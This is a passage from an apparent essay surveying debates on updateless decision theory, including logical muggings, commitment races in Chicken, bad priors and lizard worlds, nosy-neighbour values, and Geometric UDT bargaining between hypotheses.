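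Soto agreed that a well-built updateless agent doesn't avoid information, and admitted to having caricatured it in two places. He restated the conflict as a choice about whether a future action should depend on future information. More dependence lets the agent respond better to its situation, but it can also let others exploit the agent. Soto thinks no rule for this choice works for every prior. A footnote to the original post had already granted that an agent can respond well and avoid exploitation if it knows exactly which situations it will face. The agent with one evening to compute a digit knew there were only two possibilities, but most agents don't know their future situations that precisely.

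I would put the disagreement this way if it were mine to settle, but the two men were partly describing different agents.

Yudkowsky's agent has a prior good enough to decide in advance how to use anything it might learn, but Soto's agent has to decide with much worse beliefs than it will have later. Gillen's proposal is a real alternative for an agent like Soto's, because the agent would sometimes have a reason not to think but would never be bound by its early guesses about mathematics.

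How much this matters depends on how much information is harmful to learn. Soto thinks almost all deliberation is probably safe. He also mentions unpublished work by a researcher known as Diffractor, in which updateless policies are not very hard to compute and eventually earn good payoffs if the environment doesn't contain too many facts an agent would be better off not learning.

### Rewriting itself before it computes

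Slepnev's argument about successors applies directly to the observation-only agent. If it expects a mugging over a digit it hasn't computed, it would rather be an agent that pays, so it isn't reflectively consistent.

Gillen accepts this and is willing to lose some value and to have a decision theory that doesn't satisfy every desideratum. He suggests that where logical muggings are likely, the agent can bind itself by outside means, such as building another agent. An updateful evidential agent could do the same in a world full of Transparent Newcomb problems.

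The agent can still be consistent in a weaker sense, which a commenter raised about updateful agents in general. Philosophers call an agent sophisticated if it predicts what its later self will do and plans around that. A sophisticated observation-only agent knows that it will refuse to pay once it computes the digit, so it doesn't expect to receive the $10,000. It never makes a plan that it will later abandon, but it would still pay to become a different agent.

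If the agent can easily rewrite itself, however, it probably won't keep updating on new computations for long. It would still use the mathematics it already knows, but it would commit to its current odds in any mugging that depends on something it hasn't yet computed. The result looks a lot like Demski's policy selection, with the stopping day set arbitrarily by when the agent gained the power to rewrite itself.

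Soto similarly worries that outside commitments may be bad ones, because the agent has to make them before it has thought much. This problem is serious for sweeping commitments but less serious for narrow ones. An agent that expects a mugging over the trillionth digit of pi can study Omega, game theory and the rest of mathematics for as long as it likes before committing, provided it doesn't compute that digit.

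It can't do this for muggings it doesn't foresee, but these cost it little if they are rare. An agent that meets one logical-coin mugging in every million decisions loses about half a cent per decision by refusing to pay. Gillen asked whether there was any reason to expect such muggings to be common. Soto replied that the mugging itself won't be common, but equivalent situations may arise in bargaining.

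### A game of Chicken

Alice and Bob are driving towards each other, and each can swerve or dare.

| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | $50 each | Alice $0, Bob $100 |
| Alice dares | Alice $100, Bob $0 | Each loses $400 |

*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) analyses a version in which Bob can predict Alice perfectly and moves first. Alice sees his move before making her own. If her policy is to swerve when he dares, he will dare, and she gets $0. If her policy is to dare whatever he does, he will swerve, and she gets $100. An updateful Alice gets nothing, because she will swerve to avoid the crash when she sees Bob dare. An observation-only Alice gets the $100, because she learns his move by seeing it and doesn't update on what she sees.

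The post then adds a "crazy" predictor, who dares regardless of Alice's policy. If Bob is crazy with probability c, always daring is worth $100 × (1 − c) − $400 × c, or $100 − $500c. Giving way to a Bob who dares is worth $0. So Alice should always dare if c is below 0.2, even though she will crash into every crazy Bob she meets.

So far, the agent that is updateless only about observations has done as well as a fully updateless one. But as Soto points out, Alice can learn what Bob will do without watching him, by simulating him or just thinking about his incentives. Suppose Alice can run Bob's program, while Bob can only reason about her in general terms. She computes that he will dare, treats this as settled, and swerves. Bob foresees this, so he does dare. This is the Agent Simulates Predictor problem in a game of Chicken. A logically updateless Alice would dare even if she had proved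 that Bob would dare, and if Bob foresaw this, he would swerve.

This loss occurs only when the prediction happens inside a program that Alice can run. Suppose instead that Bob's employer predicts Alice's behavior and then sends one of two simple programs, one that always dares and one that always swerves. Alice can easily tell what each program does, but she learns which one was sent only by observation. She can therefore keep to a policy of daring against both, and the employer will send the one that swerves.

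### Commitment races

If thinking about an opponent can weaken a player's position, each player has a reason to commit before thinking. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how agents that care about consequences can race to make commitments, sometimes with disastrous results. An agent that commits early can influence others who are still learning about it. Waiting would let it learn more, but racing leads it to commit sooner than would otherwise be best.

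We can model the race with the same payoffs. Each player either commits to daring at once or thinks first. A player who thinks first swerves if the other has committed, and if both think first, they agree to swerve. The race is therefore itself a game of Chicken, in which committing corresponds to daring and thinking first to swerving.

Let s be the probability that the other player thinks first. Committing is worth $100 × s − $400 × (1 − s), and thinking first is worth $50 × s, so committing is better when s is above 8/9. If each player starts out 95% sure that the other will think first, each expects $75 from committing and $47.50 from thinking first, so both commit and each loses $400.

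Gillen thought examples like this showed that logical updatelessness leads to terrible decisions, not that agents need it. Two observation-only agents that follow his advice would both think first and get $50 each.

Problems arise when only one side follows it. An agent that commits early gets $100 from an agent that thinks first, which gets $0. Soto would happily give up this kind of exploitation if everyone else did, but he doubts that everyone will. Agents may start with very different priors and make commitments before their beliefs can converge.

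Gillen asked why it would matter if some agents were updateless about logic. In this model it matters a little. If players meet at random, early committers earn more than thinkers only while they make up less than one ninth of the population. At one ninth, both kinds average about $44, whereas thinkers would earn $50 among themselves. Thinkers never crash, however, and Soto suggests that cautious agents might outlast early committers for this reason, as careful gamblers outlast those who stake everything on a favourable bet. He also allows that exploitation might drain the cautious agents' resources first.

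A thinker doesn't always have to give way. A participant in the discussion proposed daring against a committed opponent just often enough that committing earns the opponent less than cooperating. If the thinker dares with probability r, the opponent expects $100 − $500r, which is less than the $50 from cooperating once r is above 0.1. An observation-only agent can follow this policy if it sees the commitment, for example if the opponent throws its steering wheel out of the window. But if it deduces the commitment by simulating the opponent, it takes the commitment as given. It then swerves, because daring with a probability of 0.1 would cost it $40 on average and gain it nothing.

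Full updatelessness doesn't solve the problem either. Soto pointed out that an opponent might respond to this kind of deterrence with an earlier commitment to punish it. Another participant thought that people were asking too much of decision theory, since games with several players can't be reduced to problems with one. Soto largely agreed that the obstacle lies in game theory. The observation-only agent therefore loses in some bargaining situations, but those losses are a poor reason to replace it with an agent that is updateless about logic as well.

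### Repairing Agent Simulates Predictor

The loss in Agent Simulates Predictor is harder to excuse than the loss in the mugging with a digit of pi. In the mugging, the agent that refuses to pay can say that the $10,000 was never possible. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent that chooses bears the whole loss, which makes the problem an all-upside case in Demski's sense.

In the comments on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski described solving such cases as "updatelessness without uncertainty", because the agent only has to recognise the better strategy, without weighing one possible self against another. He thought this was roughly the kind of updatelessness we want, and that the mixed-upside kind fails under logical uncertainty.

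We could therefore add a rule that the observation-only agent sets a computation aside if some policy leaves the agent better off whatever the result. With a perfect predictor, it would then take one box and get the million. It would also pay the Omega that asks for $100 on either parity. It would still refuse to pay in the ordinary mugging with a digit of pi, because paying loses $100 if the digit is even. With this rule, the agent would match the fully updateless one in four of the five cases.

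Demski mentions an earlier proposal, asymptotic decision theory, that handles all-upside cases but not mixed ones, so it is possible to handle the first kind without the second. He finds the idea natural in one way, since an agent that is still calculating its probabilities may already see which strategy is better. But he didn't know how to make it fit well with logical induction, and when a reader asked about it later, he said the distinction hadn't yet produced any significant results.

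The rule is also fragile, because a rare bad outcome can change what it recommends. Suppose the predictor is wrong 1% of the time. A policy of taking one box is worth $990,000 on average, and a policy of taking both is worth $11,000. But one time in a hundred, the agent that takes one box will compute that the box is empty and gain nothing by leaving $1,000 behind. Because the policy no longer leaves the agent better off for every possible result of the computation, a strict version of the rule would make it go back to taking both boxes. The same thing happens in Chicken if Alice can compute Bob's move and 1% of Bobs are crazy. Always daring is worth $95, but the strict rule forbids it because of the occasional crash.

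To collect these gains, the agent has to accept a small risk of loss and judge that risk by the probabilities it had before the computation. It therefore needs a logical prior after all, but only a rough idea of how often the predictor is wrong, which it could get by watching the predictor deal with other agents. It doesn't need odds on a digit of pi that it has already computed. It would go on believing every such digit and would set aside only the computations whose results depend on its own policy.

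## Bad priors, and how far they damage the empirical half

An agent that knew every mathematical truth would never need to be updateless about mathematics, since it would have no earlier state of ignorance to return to. But it would still need a prior about coins, predictors and the rest of the world, and that prior could be wrong. If an objection to updatelessness applies even to this agent, then limiting updatelessness to empirical questions doesn't answer it.

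### A mistake the agent never outgrows

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, argues that a prior is a set of mistaken beliefs unless it captures something about reality. A bad prior usually does little harm, because agents with reasonable priors tend to agree once they have seen enough evidence. But an updateless agent keeps judging its policies by its original prior, so it may never recover from a bad one. Wyeth adds that an agent that is also updateless about logic may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about a piece of mathematics.

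The argument about empirical priors applies to both the omniscient agent and the observation-only agent. Its extension to mathematics doesn't affect the omniscient agent, which was never wrong about mathematics. Early mathematical errors don't lastingly harm the observation-only agent unless it binds itself to a mistaken belief before correcting it.

That argument is too broad. Suppose an agent starts out 99% sure that a well is clean, and a test that is right 99.9% of the time shows poison. By the agent's prior, the water is poisonous in about 91% of the worlds with this result, so the updateless agent doesn't drink. As with Dai's urn, it acts like a Bayesian. A bad prior harms an updateless agent more than a Bayesian only when the agent's choice affects what happens in worlds it has ruled out.

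The damage from a bad prior also depends on how old the prior is. Wyeth spent a week talking to updateless decision theorists at a conference and found no agreement on how far back the agent's imagined commitments should go. On the strongest view, they go back to before the agent existed, when it knew nothing about the universe, in case somebody reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it. Starting once the agent knows some basic facts seems more sensible, but then it could simply make its commitments at that time. Wyeth answers that no real agent can think through every possible commitment at once. An omniscient agent could, so its updatelessness would amount to one very large commitment made at the start.

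Wyeth prefers an evidential agent that uses everything it currently knows to decide how to modify itself. The forum calls the modified agent "Son of EDT" (evidential decision theory). It will pay Omega if it foresaw the mugging and committed to paying, which Wyeth thinks is all we can reasonably ask.

Wyeth admits that this agent may inherit the same problem. If it can rewrite itself as soon as it is created, it may make its commitments while it knows almost nothing. It has some protection against mathematical errors, because it uses the mathematics it knows at each modification and may need to do much more mathematics before it sees any reason to modify itself. A logically omniscient agent would see the reason immediately and commit itself on the basis of its untested empirical prior. Wyeth proposes preventing a new agent from modifying itself unless its designers can safely undo the changes.

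### Lizard worlds

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* shows how a prior can mislead an agent that has plenty of evidence. Suppose the agent's prior gave it a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake and richly reward any agent whose policy is to update. The agent finds itself on Earth, where Omega offers it the usual mugging.

Let L be the prior probability of Lizard World and R the lizards' reward. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − L), and a policy of refusing is worth R × L. If L is one half, the agent refuses when R exceeds $4,950. If L is one in a million, R must exceed about $4.95 billion, but a broad prior may well include worlds with rewards that large. An updateful agent sets L to zero once it sees that it is on Earth, while an updateless agent keeps L unchanged even though it sees the same thing.

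Dai replied that ordinary Bayesians have the same trouble. A Bayesian might think it likely that a God who never intervenes in this life will reward people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Reasonable priors would presumably give such gods a low probability, and Dai thought it was up to philosophy to work out which priors are reasonable. Demski answered that an updateless agent has the lizard problem as well as the apple problem. This seems right, because an agent that updates can rule out the lizards by looking around, and an updateless agent can't. Looking around doesn't help either agent rule out the God in Dai's example, since he would reward the agent in the world it actually lives in.

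Another reader pointed out that worlds punishing a behaviour might balance worlds rewarding it. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, but he didn't expect everything to cancel out. Someone else suggested that a limited agent has better uses for its computing power than thinking about lizards. An omniscient agent doesn't have that limit, so the lizard problem should affect it at least as much as a limited agent.

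### Nosy neighbours

A similar failure can occur even when nobody in another world is handing out rewards. In *Geometric UDT* (November 2025), Demski imagines a machine that must learn whether people value rainbows or puppies. The odds are even, and the machine will find out within three seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Anything people don't value is worth nothing.

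| Policy | Values apply only to the actual world | Values apply equally to both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what they don't value | 0 | 95 |

If people care only about their own world, the best policy is to learn what they value and make it. The updateless machine does this without changing its prior. But suppose people who value rainbows care just as much about rainbows in the world where people value puppies, and people who value puppies care just as much about puppies in the rainbow world. Always making rainbows is then worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100, so the machine makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies. A researcher known as Diffractor discovered this effect and called hypotheses with such values nosy neighbours.

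The values needn't apply to both worlds equally. If people give the other world a weight of n, always making rainbows is worth 50 + 50n, while making what people value is worth 95 whatever n is, so learning loses only if n is above 0.9. When the stakes are more unequal, less nosy hypotheses are enough to make learning lose. If the puppies were worth 10 instead of 90, for example, learning would score 55 and would lose whenever n was above 0.1.

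People's values could depend on a world that isn't real because, as Demski explains, one world can contain good information about another. For example, someone in puppy world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow world. Mathematics alone can also provide this information, since some mathematical statements describe each world in detail, and people might care about the patterns they describe. Omniscience doesn't prevent this, because an omniscient agent would know all of these statements.

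One reader thought that always making rainbows was right, because if people's values apply equally in both worlds, the machine might as well make whatever takes fewer resources. Demski agreed, provided the even odds describe what people really prefer. But if people have true values that the machine hasn't learned yet, its policy has a 50% chance of being a catastrophe it could have avoided. The reader doubted that this distinction mattered once both hypotheses were nosy.

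Demski argued that we should prefer an option we know is better by our true values, even if our explicit estimate favours something else. His method guarantees that, under every hypothesis, the result is at least as good as it would be with updating. But if people value rainbows, always making rainbows gives them 200, while learning gives them only 100. His method therefore doesn't beat that policy under both hypotheses, so the argument has to rest on avoiding the worst case.

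### Revising the prior

One repair lets the agent replace its prior with a better one. The 2023 post *Open-minded updatelessness* considers agents that failed to think of a relevant possibility. When the possibility later occurs to them, a closed-minded agent sticks to its old plan, while an open-minded agent works out what prior it should have started with had it known of the possibility, and follows the best policy by that prior.

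Suppose that Alice, in the game of Chicken from the previous section, has never considered that Bob might be crazy and dare no matter what her policy is. She plans always to dare, expecting him to swerve. Then she sees him dare, and realizes he might be crazy. She decides that her prior should have given this a probability of 0.3, but she doesn't condition on having seen him dare. Under the revised prior, always daring is worth $100 − $500 × 0.3 = −$50, so she swerves and gets $0.

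A sane Bob who can foresee this will dare in order to put the idea in her head. Alice then gets $0, where a closed-minded Alice would have got $100. The post proves that an agent can't always be both optimal by its revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation, and it favors optimality. But the result depends on the 0.3, and the post has no settled method for choosing it. Reverse Bayesianism, a popular rule, preserves the ratios between the old probabilities but doesn't determine the probability of the new possibility.

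A mathematically omniscient agent might still need this repair, because it could know everything that follows from its hypotheses without having thought of every hypothesis. An agent with a complete list of possible worlds wouldn't need the repair, but its list would include Lizard World.

Demski's 2024 essay defends a wider kind of open-mindedness, in which the agent eventually learns from ordinary evidence too. Under a condition he calls Eventual Learning, the agent at time t chooses its policy using the beliefs it would have had at an earlier time f(t), which grows without limit. f(t) resembles the stopping day in his policy selection, but it also limits which evidence about the world the agent ignores.

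For example, suppose the agent uses beliefs from halfway through its life so far. It soon stops worrying about lizards. Now suppose that in week 10 Omega flips a coin and asks for $100, then returns every week with the same request, based on the same flip. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 in each week that the agent would pay when it lands this way. A standard updateless agent pays forever. The agent with the delay pays from week 10 to week 19, for a total of $1,000, and stops in week 20, when its delayed beliefs first include the flip. If Omega flips a new coin every week, the agent keeps paying, because its delayed beliefs never include the latest flip.

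This agent gives up reflective consistency. In week 10, it would rather bind itself to pay forever, and an omniscient agent with the same delay would want the same. Demski used Eventual Learning to show that updatelessness can conflict with learning, but he didn't endorse it as a requirement of rationality. He argued that people who aren't sure which prior they endorse have a reason to let their prior change. A reader objected that there is no general rule for telling safe updates from harmful ones, which is the same trade-off between learning and strategy.

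### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's later proposal, *Geometric UDT*, keeps a fixed policy but chooses it by bargaining. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and works out how well each would do if the agent simply updated. Among the policies that improve on these fallback values, it picks the one with the largest product of gains across the hypotheses. This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard model of fair agreement between people.

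In the nosy version of the rainbow problem, updating yields a utility of 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. Always making rainbows would yield zero under the puppy hypothesis, so that policy is ruled out and the machine makes what people value. There are no gains from trade between the hypotheses, because every extra rainbow means proportionally fewer puppies.

Trade becomes possible if each world is better suited to producing what people value in the other. Suppose that in either world the machine can produce 100 units of what people there value, or 300 units of what people in the other world value. Each hypothesis gets 100 if the machine updates, but 300 if it makes puppies in rainbow world and rainbows in puppy world. Each gains 200, so the product of their gains is 40,000. The staple maximizer wanted this deal from the paperclip maximizer.

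The bargained policy is also optimal under some prior, though usually not the agent's own. In the original rainbow problem with nosy values, the machine would need to give rainbows a probability of 9/19, or about 47%, instead of 50% for learning to tie with the other policies. Demski calls this the fair prior and the agent's actual prior the honest prior.

However, bargaining can also stop the agent from paying in the mugging. The 2024 essay had an example in which the agent starts with $500 and Omega asks for $100 up to five times over one coin flip. The agent maximises the product of what it ends up with on each side of the coin:

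| Times it pays | Money if Omega asks | Money if Omega rewards | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 million |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4.20 million |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6.15 million |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6.10 million |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4.05 million |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The agent pays twice in this calculation, which uses a fallback of $0 on each side. Geometric UDT instead uses what an updateful agent would get, $500 on each side. If the two sides of the coin count as separate hypotheses, the side where Omega asks for payment can only lose from a deal, so the agent never pays.

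The agent keeps paying only if we put both outcomes of the coin flip into the same hypothesis. It then bargains between hypotheses about values or laws of nature, and is updateless within each one. Demski's 2026 essay *Coherent Care* describes how a single hypothesis that covers everything gives ordinary updateless decision theory, while a fine enough division gives full updating. The method protects learning and can keep empirical updatelessness, but somebody must decide how to divide the possibilities into hypotheses. Demski says this picture isn't fully worked out.

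Bargaining also breaks down if two hypotheses have exactly opposite values. Whatever helps one hurts the other, so at least one of them never gains and the product of gains can't rise above zero. The method then scores the fallback the same as a policy that would help every other hypothesis. If the set of hypotheses is so broad that each has an exact opposite, no policy can help one without hurting another. Demski suggests looking instead for a policy that is good for a large coalition of hypotheses. None of these difficulties depends on ignorance of mathematics, so an agent that knew all of mathematics would face them too.

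### Where the prior comes from

*Coherent Care* concedes that an updateless agent does best only if it has a suitable prior, which it must supply itself. For Demski, one of the main philosophical questions for updateless decision theory is what a prior is in real life, including which mathematical truths it should contain.

Setting logic aside removes only the mathematical part of that question. An omniscient agent's prior contains every mathematical truth, and an observation-only agent's prior contains whatever it has computed so far, but this mathematics doesn't help either agent decide how likely lizards are. Demski also warns that real agents can be deeply mistaken about their circumstances, and that Bayesian learning doesn't guarantee that their probabilities will come to match the world. The problem is worse when an agent acquires new concepts, since its old prior may not cover them.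 He suggests that the agent could keep a prior alongside its current beliefs and revise both, which would be a form of open-mindedness.

### Acts, plans and later selves

Other critics would object even if the agent had a perfect prior. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) separates which act is right from what sort of person to be. He argues that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even if the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. According to Demski, who disagrees, Daniel Herrmann holds much the same view of acts and policies.

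This would leave empirical updatelessness intact as a theory of policies, but someone who has seen the coin could still ask why they should follow the best policy. Demski answers that an agent is a set of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't set those decisions against one another. That is a reason to judge acts and policies by one standard, but an updateful theorist can reply that the purpose is to do well in the real world. This dispute arises even over an ordinary coin, so omniscience doesn't affect it.

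The demand for consistency over time is also less decisive than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a dynamic choice problem as a series of choices that serves a person's concerns badly, even though each choice seems to serve them well. In the comments on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Kollin pointed out that the sophisticated agent from the previous section, which never plans to pay Omega, is already dynamically consistent.

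Dai replied that an agent using sophisticated choice would still rather become one that pays. Philosophers call a decision theory self-recommending if, by its own standards, an agent may use it. Kollin agreed that sophisticated choice seems to fail this test, but asked whether failing it is a fault. An omniscient sophisticated agent would fail in the same way, so the argument for empirical updatelessness can't rely on dynamic consistency alone and also needs self-recommendation.

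In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni denies that dynamic inconsistency is a fault. Drawing on the philosopher Brian Hedden, he treats a person's earlier and later selves as separate decision-makers, neither of whom is obliged to carry out the other's plans. If the earlier self can bind the later one, it should, and updatelessness is unnecessary. If it only intends something, the later self is free to ignore that intention. DiGiovanni accepts that convincing yourself of updatelessness in advance might be beneficial, but argues that this can't justify logical updatelessness, because there was never an earlier self that didn't yet know whether it would exist.

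That last point works against the agent that plants flowers in order to be created. It is weaker against the mugging with a digit of pi, because an earlier self that hadn't computed the digit may well have existed. The main objection is just as strong for a coin as for a digit, and it would still apply to an omniscient agent.

There is also a technical reason to doubt that an agent would choose an updateless successor. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden imagines that Alice and Bob each build a successor, and the successors then play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can build a successor that always keeps its dollar or one that follows updateless evidential theory. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will build the updateless kind, and that her choice of successor is no evidence about his. Two updateless successors would almost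 certainly choose alike, so each would pay.

If Alice builds the updateless successor, she expects 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4. If she builds the one that keeps its dollar, she expects $5, because Bob's choice doesn't depend on hers. So she doesn't want an updateless successor. Its choice would be correlated with that of Bob's successor, but Alice's own choice isn't.

Demski replied that a tiling theorem could assume this problem away by requiring that an action have the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that enforces it. He considered this similar to assuming that an environment responds only to an agent's policy. Finnveden thought the requirement was a big assumption in practice, because a human who programs a machine today probably has more in common with other humans than with the far more powerful machine that acts on the program a thousand years later.

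Omniscience would weaken this objection, since much of the correlation between similar programs comes from not knowing what they will do. It wouldn't remove the objection entirely, because Alice could know what every program does and still not know which one Bob will choose. The objection also affects Wyeth's alternative. Finnveden argues that the successor of an evidential agent would try to benefit those its parent was correlated with when the parent modified itself, and would ignore its own correlations. The successor would therefore pay Omega if its parent had planned for the mugging, but it might refuse to cooperate with a twin it met later.
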